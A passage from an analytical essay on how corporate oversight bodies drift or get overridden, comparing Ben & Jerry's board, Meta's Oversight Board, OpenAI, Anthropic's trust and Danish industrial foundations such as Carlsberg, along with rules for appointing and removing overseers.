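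Cohen called the appointments unauthorised. A spokeswoman told the Dutch news agency ANP that Magnum had nothing to do with them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. Her denial is not very reassuring, because Magnum indirectly owns all of Ben & Jerry's and the only directors left in office were linked to the parent company.

### Renewal or a purge of critics?

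Magnum's case for board renewal has some merit. Nine years is a common limit on directors' terms, and Mittal had served for 18. The independent directors chose their own successors, and nobody outside the group could remove them. A board like that can drift without anyone noticing and may come to treat its members' political priorities as the company's historical mission.

In September 2026 Magnum also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's 26-page *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) answers the earlier accusations. Some of those concerned how she responded to the company's own investigations, such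 as her objection to a voluntary interview during the audit.

The worst of these accusations, if true, would be a good reason to remove one director, which the agreement allowed if her colleagues agreed. It would not explain why the other five had to leave too, or why Magnum blocked Miller, who had never served on the board.

The timing also counts against Magnum. If it had wanted only to bring in new people, it could have phased in the limit over several years, so that the remaining independent directors could choose each replacement. Instead, it applied the limit retroactively, within days of taking over and during a lawsuit that those directors had brought. Renewal may have been one motive, but the critics' explanation fits the facts better, because the rules removed every director who could oppose the parent and then stopped the old directors from choosing their successors.

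The new directors may still turn out to be independent. Their careers suggest they would be uncomfortable defending censorship, and the company still speaks out on politics. In September 2026 its spokesperson pointed to a recent post criticising the Trump administration over mail-in voting and to a campaign called "Fudge Fascism", according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). These examples count against Cohen's claim that the brand now shies away from criticising Trump. But the spokesperson's list of causes, which included refugees, abortion rights and cannabis, did not mention Gaza. A better test will come when the new directors want to publish something that Magnum strongly opposes.

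The Foundation is in a worse position. The brief alleges that Magnum made further funding conditional on term limits for the Foundation's trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company. Magnum says it remains "firmly committed" to funding the Foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*), but it had told the Foundation to leave its offices by 15 July 2026. That day the Foundation announced that it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless it won in court (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*). In August the company signalled that it would replace the Foundation entirely (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*). The court case is likely to continue into 2027, so the Foundation could win after it has already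 suspended operations.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, now Meta, published a charter for its Oversight Board in 2019. Users who think the company wrongly removed a post or left one up can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to take. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also consider applying the ruling to other posts with the same content in a similar context, but it decides whether this is technically and operationally feasible.

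The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to publicly but does not have to adopt. In effect, the board has a veto over single posts and an advisory role on everything else. It cannot appoint Meta's directors or dismiss its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

To limit its financial control over the Oversight Board, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and pledged another $150 million in 2022. The trustees pay the board's members and staff, so Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off their salaries. However, Meta appointed the first trustees and decides whether to add more money when the trust runs low.

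Meta also picked the board's first four co-chairs, and together they chose the other 16 original members. Since then, a committee of the board has selected candidates and the trustees have formally appointed them. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. This is a nine-year limit like Magnum's, but all the members knew about it when they joined. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but the charter forbids them to remove anyone because of a decision on content. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board, whereas Magnum didn't need the independent directors' agreement to change the rules at Ben & Jerry's.

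The Oversight Board can review only a tiny share of what Meta does. By the end of 2021 users had sent it more than a million appeals, but it had decided only 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. This reversal rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because the board picks difficult and important cases.

The Oversight Board's advice reaches further, since one rule change can affect millions of posts. The board made 86 recommendations by the end of 2021 and 191 by April 2023. By its own count, Meta had fully or partly carried out about two-thirds of the 191 or reported progress on them. This figure can overstate the board's influence, because "progress" can mean a plan that Meta later abandons, and a small clarification counts as much as a costly reform.

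The Oversight Board's best-known case shows both the strength and the limits of its position. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but criticised the company for making the suspension indefinite, a penalty that did not exist in Facebook's rules. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook complied by setting the suspension at two years. The board also disclosed that the company had refused to answer several of its questions.

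### The moderation changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, including speech about immigrants and transgender people, and cut back automatic enforcement against less serious violations. These decisions affected far more posts than all of the board's rulings combined. The board had no power to stop them because none was an appeal about a particular post.

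The Oversight Board's first response was mild, and it welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. The board was more critical in April 2025, when it wrote alongside a group of case decisions that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not disclosed what it had done beforehand, if anything, to assess their effects on human rights. It recommended that Meta assess those effects and publish the results.

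In the same group of decisions, the board ordered Meta to remove three posts from the time of the 2024 riots in Britain, but most of its members agreed with Meta's decisions to leave up two videos about transgender people. The board could overrule Meta on individual posts and criticise how Meta had made its new, looser policy, but it could not bring back the old one.

Meta had kept the biggest decisions for itself when it wrote the charter, so this was not disuse of a power the board held. The risk of such a board is that the public takes its independence on small questions as a sign that someone also checks the large ones.

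### Money, interpretation and published reasons

| | Ben & Jerry's independent board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the money | The parent, which can withhold payments to the Foundation while a dispute continues | Trustees control what Meta has already paid, and Meta decides on later contributions |
| Who interprets the founding agreement | The parent at first, then a court if someone has standing | Meta decides what is feasible or lawful when it carries out a ruling |
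| Who can change the rules | The parent did so alone, and the former directors are challenging this | Meta, the trustees and the board must agree |
| What the public can read | Mostly court filings, after a dispute has begun | Reasoned decisions, and Meta's replies to recommendations |

Meta's trust gives its Oversight Board time that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation did not have. If Meta stopped funding the board, it could spend what was left in the trust and publish its objections. After the Foundation's funding stopped, it joined the lawsuit and set a date for suspending operations. Such a trust protects an oversight body only until the money runs out, so overseers may become more cautious as the next contribution approaches.

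The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had broader powers than the Oversight Board, including a say over products and trademarks, but nobody could reliably enforce those powers. The Oversight Board's binding powers are narrow. Meta loses little by obeying a ruling about one post, and it has not had to show that it would obey one that cost it a great deal of money.

Publication has helped expose disagreements in both cases. The Oversight Board's decisions let anyone compare what the board asked for with what Meta did, and see when Meta refused to answer the board's questions. At Ben & Jerry's, the parent could block the company's public statements, so the disagreement became fully visible only when the directors sued. By then each side was writing for a judge, and readers had to work out what had happened from allegations and denials.

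## The ways such bodies drift, compared across the cases

Magnum's new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board can be seen as either renewal or a purge, and the same is true of most changes to an oversight body. Three questions help to tell drift from a justified change: whether the people who made the change had the authority to do so, whether they published reasons that fit the mandate, and whether such changes repeatedly favour people with money at stake, including the overseers.

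The Hershey trustees openly amended their deed to admit children of every race and, later, girls. These amendments are easy to justify, because a school for poor children serves its purpose at least as well when it admits all of them, and nobody profited from the change.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring is harder to judge. The nonprofit's board agreed to it, and the two attorneys general who could have challenged it chose not to. OpenAI publicly argued that donations and capped profits could not pay for artificial general intelligence, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports. That reason fits a mandate to benefit humanity if OpenAI has to stay at the front of the field to do so, but whether it has to is open to dispute.

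OpenAI's changes to investor returns suggest that it has drifted from its mandate. In 2019 the nonprofit let investors earn returns for the first time, up to a limit. It later proposed to give up control of the business, but dropped the idea after the attorneys general intervened. In 2025 it removed the limit on returns.

OpenAI was admittedly far from reaching the cap. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion is $1.3 trillion, and the company was worth about $500 billion when it restructured. But OpenAI hopes to grow far beyond that, and if it does, the nonprofit will no longer have a claim to the profits above the cap. The restructuring was probably an authorised change made under pressure for capital, and the record does not establish drift. If the Foundation now weakened its Class N rights to please investors before a stock market listing,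 the pattern would be much harder to defend.

### How good companies turn bad in theory

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives a formal economic account of why companies abandon good intentions, which it calls "amoral drift". The term describes a company's behaviour, and an oversight body can stay faithful to its mandate while the company it oversees drifts.

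In their example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or earn $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The clean method leaves society $100 better off, compared with $90 for the other. Suppose a shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 (she ignores it) and 1 (she counts it in full). She votes for the clean method if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which means λ must be greater than 5/6. If every shareholder has a λ of 0.9, they all vote for the clean method.

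Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and says that if he gets more than half of the shares, he will force out the remaining holders at a price that values the company at $110. A small shareholder knows that her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, she gets more by selling now. If it fails, she has still sold at the higher price and can buy her shares back at a price that values the company at $100. So everyone sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $30. A board that foresees this may switch first to keep control.

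Nobody has a financial reason to buy the dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a business that would then earn $100.

Hart and Zingales concede that this danger has shrunk. Delaware law now makes it difficult for a bidder to pay the last shareholders much less than the first, and companies' takeover defences in effect force the bidder to win a vote. In their view, the remaining problem is that many boards mistakenly believe they must maximise the share price. According to ProMarket, the drift also need not happen if shareholders follow Kant's rule of acting only as they could want everyone to act. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales observe that shareholders sometimes push companies into steps that may lower their market value. Amoral drift therefore depends on takeover rules and shareholders' morals, and companies can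 also drift in the opposite direction.

### Staff and suppliers in place of shareholders

Hostile bidders could not easily threaten OpenAI or Anthropic while both were private companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the companies' founders defended the mission against shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and could cripple the company by leaving. The chapter concludes that drift may be inevitable, though some of its premises are stronger than others.

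The argument that competition causes drift assumes that keeping to the mission costs money that a company under competition cannot spare. Hart and Zingales show that competition can have the opposite effect. When many rivals push prices down, the dirty method also earns little, so a company gives up less by staying clean. But with only two competitors, the careful one may lose the whole market to a careless one that does more damage. Advanced AI, with its handful of leading developers, looks more like the second situation, and Anthropic reasons similarly about pausing alone. So the premise holds, but a company that gives way to competition has not necessarily betrayed its mission.

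The chapter also assumes that shares turn employees into profit-seekers. OpenAI's staff did have a lot to lose in November 2023. A pending share sale valued the company at almost three times its price a year earlier, and after Altman's dismissal outside investors considered valuing the shares at zero. But the employees who signed the letter to the board gave another motive. In their letter they accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company", as Fan and Nguyen report, and they rejected the view that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

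People protecting their shares could have written the same letter, so it doesn't show whether the signers were doing that. Comparing employees who held shares with those who didn't would help, but more than nine in ten employees signed, so there are few non-signers to include in the comparison. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened.

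Its claim that the company could not replace these people is well supported. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. But researchers who want more caution are also scarce, and could in principle threaten to leave too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and it carried on without them. Being hard to replace gave the staff power in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them all at once. A group that wanted OpenAI to slow down would need a similar offer, and few employers would profit from making one.

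The last premise is that nobody counterbalances staff and suppliers. Events after the chapter appeared in March 2025 are evidence against this. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who don't depend on OpenAI's employees or on Microsoft, kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. At Anthropic, however, staff may have gained power, if thezvi is right that employees can now join the founders in overruling the trust.

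Even if every premise held, the argument would better explain how a body loses power than how it drifts from its mandate. The four directors who dismissed Altman used their strongest power against the person they oversaw, and they lost. Staff and investors can make a faithful body powerless without changing its overseers' minds. The overseers' conduct is more likely to change when new people replace them. According to the chapter, OpenAI's safety-focused directors were replaced by people mostly from the top of government and the technology industry.

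### Overseers who do too much

Amoral drift is a shift towards profit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about the opposite problem, overseers who go too far in pursuing the mission. Investors cannot replace these overseers, and nobody can reward them for serving the mission well, so they may harm both investors and the mission. When the Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales in the West Bank, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell there permanently. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors removed Altman at least partly for the sake of safety, but he returned, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left.

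This is a useful correction, but it is based on two companies, and Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. In both cases, the harm to the mission came from someone else's response. Unilever went around a board that had an express say over the trademark, and Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff. Overseers who lose a fight were not necessarily wrong to start it, but they should first consider whether they are likely to lose and what will happen if they do.

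Fried and Reiter also argue that the Ben & Jerry's directors exceeded their mandate. The merger agreement protects a "historical" social mission, the company's documents list sustainable farming and opposition to a cattle growth hormone among its priorities, and the articles of incorporation describe the mission as "nonpartisan". But the same articles also refer to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", and the board had supported Barack Obama's presidency with an ice cream flavour in 2009 without a public fight. The boycott stretched the mandate to cover a new and divisive subject, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the directors exceeded it.

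The directors had no evident financial interest in the boycott, so asking who profits from a change will miss overseers who pursue a cause of their own. In such cases, the overseers' authority and reasons need closer attention.

### Seven routes

Anthropic's trust is the clearest case of disuse, because it left board seats empty for months after gaining the right to fill them. Gadinis (2026) points out in lecture slides that a company's legal form can give committed people the freedom to protect a mission but cannot guarantee how they will use it.

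Overseers can also be captured through appointments, when the people they check influence who joins them. Hart and Zingales suggest a founder could entrench a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. They think this usually works in charitable foundations, with exceptions such as the Ford Foundation, but rarely in companies. OpenAI's nonprofit had such a board until November 2023, when its directors had to negotiate their replacements with Altman while he consulted Microsoft.

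Such bodies can depend on the company for money, as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation did on the parent company, or for information, as Toner and McCauley did on OpenAI's managers.

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so their duties overlap. Separation has a drawback too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the 2023 directors were too far from the daily business to anticipate how staff and Microsoft would react.

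Overseers may rewrite the mandate itself. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI's founding goal in 2015 was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that it dropped those words from its mission statement in 2019, when it began taking investors' money. This is the closest example, but a weak one, because the binding purpose clause of 2015, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes, never contained the phrase. Changing a binding text is slow and visible, so overseers who want to depart from their mandate will probably find it easier to do so without changing the text.

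An outside party can override overseers who were serving the mandate faithfully, as Magnum may have done at Ben & Jerry's through its eligibility rules. Any drift in such a case comes afterwards, in how the body that takes over acts.

Finally, overseers may serve themselves, as Hershey's trustees did through high pay and long tenure. They may also widen their own remit, as critics of the Ben & Jerry's boycott accuse the company's directors of doing.

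In the table, "likely" means that, on balance, the evidence suggests this happened, and "disputed" means there is serious evidence on both sides. "Exposed" means the arrangement makes the route possible but no instance is known. A dash means the cases give no particular reason for concern.

| Body | Disuse | Appointments | Dependence | Overlapping duties | Rewritten mandate | Override | Self-interest or wider remit |
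|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, to 2024 | – | Likely | Likely | Exposed | Disputed | – | Disputed |
| OpenAI Foundation, from 2025 | Disputed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | – | – | Exposed |
| Anthropic's trust | Likely | Exposed | Exposed | – | – | Exposed | – |
| Hershey Trust | Disputed | – | – | Exposed | – | Disputed | Likely |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | – | – | – | Exposed | – | – | – |
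| Ben & Jerry's independent board | – | Likely | Likely | – | – | Likely | Disputed |
| Meta's Oversight Board | – | – | Exposed | – | – | – | – |

One route can lead to another. At Ben & Jerry's, the override emptied seats that people linked to the parent company could then fill. The Hershey Trust appears under "override" because Pennsylvania's 2002 law required its trustees to weigh the town's interests. Novo Nordisk's row is nearly empty partly because the foundation's mandate includes the company's success.

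### What an unused power can mean

If a trust has never removed a director, as seems to be true of Anthropic's, the reason may be neglect, successful deterrence or the lack of any need to remove one. The public record alone isn't enough to determine which, because it would look the same in all three cases.

Overseers who seem inactive may be influencing decisions out of public view, as the board of Ben & Jerry's may have done in 2008. That year the company's chief executive proposed closing its plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board's 2022 court complaint, which Fried and Reiter cite, the directors objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission, and Unilever dropped the plan, although the agreement gave the board no veto over factory closures. The board had a reason to tell the story in its own favour.

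To tell the explanations apart, an observer would first need to know whether the overseers had occasion to act and when they heard of it. It is not known whether the warnings before the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) occasion to act, or when, if ever, its members heard of them. Even if they knew and did nothing, a sensible reason recorded at the time would show that they had used their judgment.

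If overseers successfully deter managers, there should be evidence of it inside the company. Managers will ask for the overseers' opinion before committing to a plan, and will sometimes change a plan after an objection. Kolter's testimony about two delayed models is evidence of this kind for the SSC.

A changed plan is stronger evidence that overseers are watchful than an unchanged plan is that they are idle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers change six in ten risky plans when their overseers are watchful and one in ten, for other reasons, when the overseers are idle. One changed plan then multiplies the odds that the overseers are watchful by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1). One unchanged plan multiplies the odds that they are idle by only 2.25 (0.9 ÷ 0.4), because watchful overseers may have agreed with it. If three unrelated plans in a row are unchanged, the odds that the overseers are idle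 rise about elevenfold.

Overseers can deter managers only if they are ready to act, which requires enough members, some idea of whom they would appoint, and advisers who do not work for the company. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's trust was short of trustees and had not filled its empty seat on the board, so managers had less reason to fear it. Deterrence is therefore a less convincing explanation for that period.

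Empty seats are also easier to interpret than unused vetoes or removal powers. An unused veto may mean only that nobody proposed anything dangerous, whereas a vacant seat is an immediate reason to elect a director. A careful search can explain a delay of a few months, but it is a weaker explanation when delays recur, as they did at Anthropic.

An observer can also watch what a company does after its overseers leave. If it soon does what they used to oppose, they were probably holding it back. Ben & Jerry's did not list Gaza among its causes after its old directors left, but this may be weak evidence that they had made a difference. Unilever had already blocked statements on Gaza while they were in office, so their departure may have changed little about what the company could publish.

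## Choosing, renewing and removing the overseers

The disputes at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both ended with new overseers. Founders who set up an oversight body cannot foresee such a dispute, but they can decide in advance who fills an empty seat, how long an overseer may serve and who can remove one.

### Seven ways to fill a seat

| Who fills the seat | What this protects against | What it exposes the body to |
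|---|---|---|
| The sitting overseers | Investors or executives who want to pack the body | A closed circle that keeps choosing people like itself |
| The sitting overseers, after consulting the company or with its consent | Newcomers who cannot work with the company | Executives who steer the choice, or block it if they must consent |
| The founders | Early overseers who do not understand the mission | Loyalty to founders who still run the company |
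| The staff | Overseers who do not know what happens inside | Voters who hold shares or depend on the chief executive |
| An outside institution | Executives and a closed circle alike | The institution's own interests and its ignorance of the business |
| A public official | A body that answers to nobody outside | Party politics and popular pressure |
| A lottery | Anyone who wants to control the choice | Members who know little and lean on the company's experts |

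Thomsen and Degn (2014), in *The Charters of Industrial Foundations*, read the charters of 118 Danish foundations that own companies and found that 90 percent let the board elect at least some of its own members. In 27 percent, another party, such as the Danish bar association, appoints at least one member. Some charters use both methods.

Some overseers, such as Anthropic's trustees, must consult the company about appointments, so executives can warn them about a bad candidate but cannot block one. Where the company must consent, executives can reject every critic and wait for someone they like.

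A 1988 Danish law let cooperative savings associations become listed companies controlled by foundations, and each bank's board appointed most of its foundation's board from among its own directors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that only 6 of the 17 converted associations survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and the foundations' weak monitoring was partly blamed. In 2011 parliament stopped the banks' boards from appointing a majority of the foundations' board members. Banks with other kinds of owners also failed in 2008, so the appointment rule may explain only a small part of the failures, but it is hard to see how a foundation run mostly by its bank's directors could have restrained the bank. Danish law now also forbids a company's executives to appoint board members of the foundation that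 controls it, unless an older charter allows it.

Founders who go on choosing overseers while they run the company are choosing their own judges.

Danish employees can elect a third of the board of a foundation that owns their company, but they did so in only 21 percent of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied. Staff may also have influence without board seats. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that German foundation-owned companies are more labour-intensive than similar firms, which fits the paper's idea that other groups gain influence where there are no owners. At OpenAI in 2023, overseers elected by staff would probably have wanted Altman back within days of his firing.

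Mike Fisher's fight over Hershey while he was running for governor suggests that an elected official who could appoint board members might use that power for political gain. Officials may be more useful as a backstop, like the Danish Business Authority, which appoints a foundation's board members only when the foundation fails to.

None of the bodies from Hershey to Anthropic chooses its members by lot. A company could avoid picking novices by drawing from a list of qualified people, but whoever compiled the list would then have much of the power that the lottery was meant to remove.

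### The Carlsberg Foundation

The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and later left it his brewery. He asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to choose five professors to run the foundation. His reason, quoted in the Carlsberg Foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024), was that no other Danish institution was free of "non-scientific motives and influences".

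The Academy still elects all five members of the Carlsberg Foundation's board. The foundation's charter requires the board to keep at least 51 percent of the votes in the brewing company and to use those votes to perfect the art of making beer, "regardless of immediate profit".

The Academy has about 500 members. About 375 of them, those who are Danish or live or work in Denmark, can vote and stand for the board. Three seats go to natural scientists and two to people from the humanities and social sciences.

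The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters (2022) describes the election in its statutes. The outgoing member's section of the Academy considers the seat first. Candidates explain in writing why they want it, then answer questions at a meeting of the whole Academy. At least two weeks later, the members vote by secret ballot. A candidate needs more than half of the votes to win. If nobody gets that many, the candidate in last place drops out and the members vote again. If the last two candidates tie twice, they draw lots. An unopposed sitting member can win re-election at the first meeting.

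Members serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year. They can stand again, but must leave at the end of the year in which they turn 70 or reach 15 years on the board. Anyone who fills a seat mid-term serves only the rest of that term, so that one term still ends each year.

The Academy must approve the board's pay and any change to the charter, but only a unanimous board can propose a charter change. The foundation's list of the Academy's powers does not include dismissing a board member during a term. If the Academy lost confidence in the whole board and nobody resigned, it would need three annual elections to replace a majority.

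The Academy also depends on the board it appoints. The board sets the size of the Academy's annual grant, and the Academy uses three floors of the foundation's building rent-free. Many of the electors are researchers who might want foundation grants themselves. These ties could make the Academy slow to challenge a board that treats scientists generously, though they give the brewing company's managers no say in appointments. The Academy is also self-perpetuating, since its members elect new ones, but a few hundred scholars are harder to capture than five.

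Outside appointment did not keep the foundation separate from the company. After the brewer listed its shares in 1970, all five foundation members traditionally sat on the brewer's board. The Carlsberg Foundation (2021) announced that it would nominate only two from 2023, citing good governance and the need for more industry knowledge and global business experience. According to the Carlsberg Group's *Supervisory Board*, the brewer has had an independent chair since 2022, and the foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, is deputy chair.

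The narrow pool of candidates also has drawbacks. Copenhagen Business School (2022) notes that every chair before Schultz was a male professor. Slides from PwC (2026) reproduce an old press comment questioning whether this was "probably the weirdest board in the world", because academics controlled a brewer preparing a large takeover. The takeover gave Carlsberg full ownership of a Russian brewing group, and the same slides put the company's total loss in Russia at 47 billion kroner. Experienced business people might have made the same purchase, so the loss is weak evidence against professors as owners.

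### An illustrative example: five new overseers

Suppose five successors replace five overseers, and each independently turns out to favour management with probability p. The probability that at least three of the five successors favour management is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If an outside institution fills two of the seats and its choices never favour management, management needs all three of the others, which it wins with probability p³. The table also shows the results if the institution's choices favour management one time in ten or half the time.

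| p | Overseers fill all five seats | Outsider fills two, never favouring management | Outsider fills two, 10% favour management | Outsider fills two, 50% favour management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 34% | 43% | 72% |

Reserved seats help a lot if the outsider chooses well. In the top row, however, an outsider who chooses badly half the time leaves the body worse off than if the overseers had filled every seat.

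The model's weakest assumption is that the choices are independent. If the same chair and the same search firm select everyone, the successors may all turn out alike. In the extreme case, there is a probability p that management wins every seat the overseers fill, and otherwise it wins none. Its chance of a majority is then p whether the overseers fill five seats or three, so reserving two seats for outsiders doesn't reduce it. The two outsiders could still object, ask for documents or resign in public.

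Overseers are also seldom all replaced at once. The first successors help choose the later ones, so p can rise as the body changes. The model leaves out vacancies and assumes that overseers never change their minds after they join. An overseer who sides with management may still be serving the mandate, because management may be right.

### Terms, staggering and limits

One-year terms, like those of Anthropic's trustees, let colleagues quickly drop a member who never reads the board papers, but they make it just as easy to drop a dissenter. If a simple majority decides renewals, three like-minded trustees could remove the other two within a year without giving a reason.

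An overseer with a long, non-renewable term has little to fear from colleagues or the company, but a bad appointee also stays longer. If a board has five seats with single nine-year terms, evenly staggered, a seat opens every 1.8 years. An appointer who wants to replace a majority may therefore have to wait 5.4 years, compared with three years at Carlsberg.

An overseer with a renewable term has to satisfy whoever decides on reappointment, and the pressure to do so grows as the term nears its end. This pressure is useful if the person deciding cares about the mandate, but harmful if the chief executive decides.

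Denmark's committee on foundation governance recommends terms of two to four years. In its comment on terms, the committee asks for a sensible balance between replacement and continuity, according to Deloitte's *Adjusted recommendations on foundation governance*. The Carlsberg Foundation's members serve five years because its charter requires it, as its *Good foundation governance* (2026) explains.

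Term limits force out good members along with stale ones, but they spare colleagues from having to ask someone to leave. The committee no longer counts someone as independent after twelve years on a board. Thomsen and Degn found age limits, most often 70, in 61 percent of charters. Foundations with an age limit also earned higher returns, but this could be chance, since testing two dozen provisions will produce a few such differences anyway.

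A term limit's effect on a sitting board depends on when the limit begins. Carlsberg's 15-year limit covers only members elected after 25 April 2012, so nobody could use it to remove the board sitting at the time. Ben & Jerry's counted years already served toward its nine-year limit.

### Removal and empty seats

Removal for cause lets overseers disagree without losing their seats, as long as the causes are narrow. The Carlsberg Foundation (2025) requires members to stand down if they go bankrupt, commit an unworthy act, or prove unable or unsuitable to serve. The rule does not specify who decides that someone is unsuitable, and a majority could apply the word to a troublesome colleague. A rule about missed meetings would be harder to abuse, but it would not remove an overseer who attends every meeting and approves everything.

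A court or regulator is a fairer judge of an overseer than colleagues are, but is usually reluctant to step in. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case in which the Danish regulator had used its power to replace a foundation's board members, and it involved a foundation created to evade creditors.

Vacancies give the remaining members more power. Carlsberg's five-member board can decide with three present, so two votes can then carry a motion. A founding document can set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, after which a court or another outside appointer fills the seat. But a deadline gives overseers a reason to delay if they prefer the person the outside appointer would probably choose, and it can push the others to appoint someone hastily. Anthropic's trust has no known deadline for filling vacancies and has lacked a full set of trustees since 2023.

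### Expertise, pay and later jobs

Reserving a seat for a specialist ensures that someone can follow the technical argument. Anthropic's trust has no specialist in AI safety at present. The drawback of reserving a seat is that most people with deep knowledge of advanced AI have worked for the few companies that build it, or with those companies' staff. The Carlsberg foundation's rules divide its seats by academic field and require no business experience, which is one reason the foundation now leaves more of the brewer's board to others.

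Low pay discourages people who want the seat for the money. Board members of the Danish foundations received about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what listed companies paid their directors, and a tenth received nothing. Their average age was 64. Hansmann and Thomsen infer that such people are not trying to impress a future employer. Younger overseers may be trying to, and one of Anthropic's trustees left the trust for a senior job at the company. Barring overseers from working for the company for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation to please it, but would also deter specialists with few other places to work.

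Carlsberg's conflict rules are unusually precise because its board members are researchers who award grants to other researchers. A member who has worked or published with an applicant in the last five years may have to leave the room, depending on how close the collaboration was. If there are ten applicants or fewer, a member with a conflict over one is normally excluded from considering any of them. The minutes must record what the board decided about each conflict. Members cannot receive grants themselves.

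Gifts to an overseer's employer can create the same problem. Bygningsfonden, a Danish foundation, reproduces Danish criteria under which a foundation's board member is not independent if he or she manages an organisation that has regularly received major donations from the foundation in the last five years. By that standard, the head of an institute that an AI company regularly funds would not be an independent overseer of that company.

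### Does self-perpetuation protect a mission?

Founders who let overseers choose their successors hope that each new overseer will share the founders' purpose. Hansmann and Thomsen noticed that directors of Danish foundations often described their job in the terms the founder had used in the charter. They suggest that this sense of succeeding the founder may explain why the companies the foundations own do about as well as others. The lack of a celebrated founder may also explain why the savings banks' foundations supervised them so badly.

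The comparison probably makes the foundations look somewhat better than they should, because foreign buyers often acquire Denmark's most profitable ordinary companies, which removes them from the stock exchange and the data. Hansmann and Thomsen also dispute Klick and Sitkoff's pessimism about Hershey, pointing out that the company's shares outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the attempted sale.

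Good profits do not show that overseers kept to the mission, and Danish foundations' charters give some reason to doubt that they did. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of charters that expressly allowed the foundation to sell its company rose from 34 to 46 percent, while the share that prohibited it fell from 19 to 11 percent. Boards propose such changes and the regulator approves them. Some were probably sensible, since overseers who can sell a company may be stricter with it. But most of these boards chose their own members, and they loosened founders' terms quite readily. The Carlsberg Foundation's board also loosened its terms, with the Academy's consent. In 1970 the foundation had to keep 51 percent of the brewer's shares, but since 2013 it has needed only 51 percent of the votes, which lets the brewer raise more capital.

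Critics of self-perpetuating boards argue that nobody can correct one that goes wrong. The Danish boards do look rather closed, since their members were almost ten years older than directors of investor-owned companies and served longer, and only 7 percent were under 50. But Thomsen and Degn found that foundations whose charters provided for self-election earned 4.6 percent on their assets, while the rest earned 1.8 percent. Foundations with an outside appointer earned 3.0 percent, and those without one earned 4.3 percent. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and only about 22 of the 118 charters did not provide for self-election in 2010, so the data cannot show which method works better.

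Separation from the company may matter more than who makes the appointments. Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies did best when their directors held some of the foundation's board seats but no more than a quarter, which usually meant one or two people. Companies with more overlap or none did worse, perhaps because a foundation with no link to the company learns too little about it. Performance was also better where a broader index of separation was higher, but this link disappeared when each company was compared with itself over time. The boards changed so little in five years that this test was unlikely to detect a benefit.

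### Trade-offs among the rules

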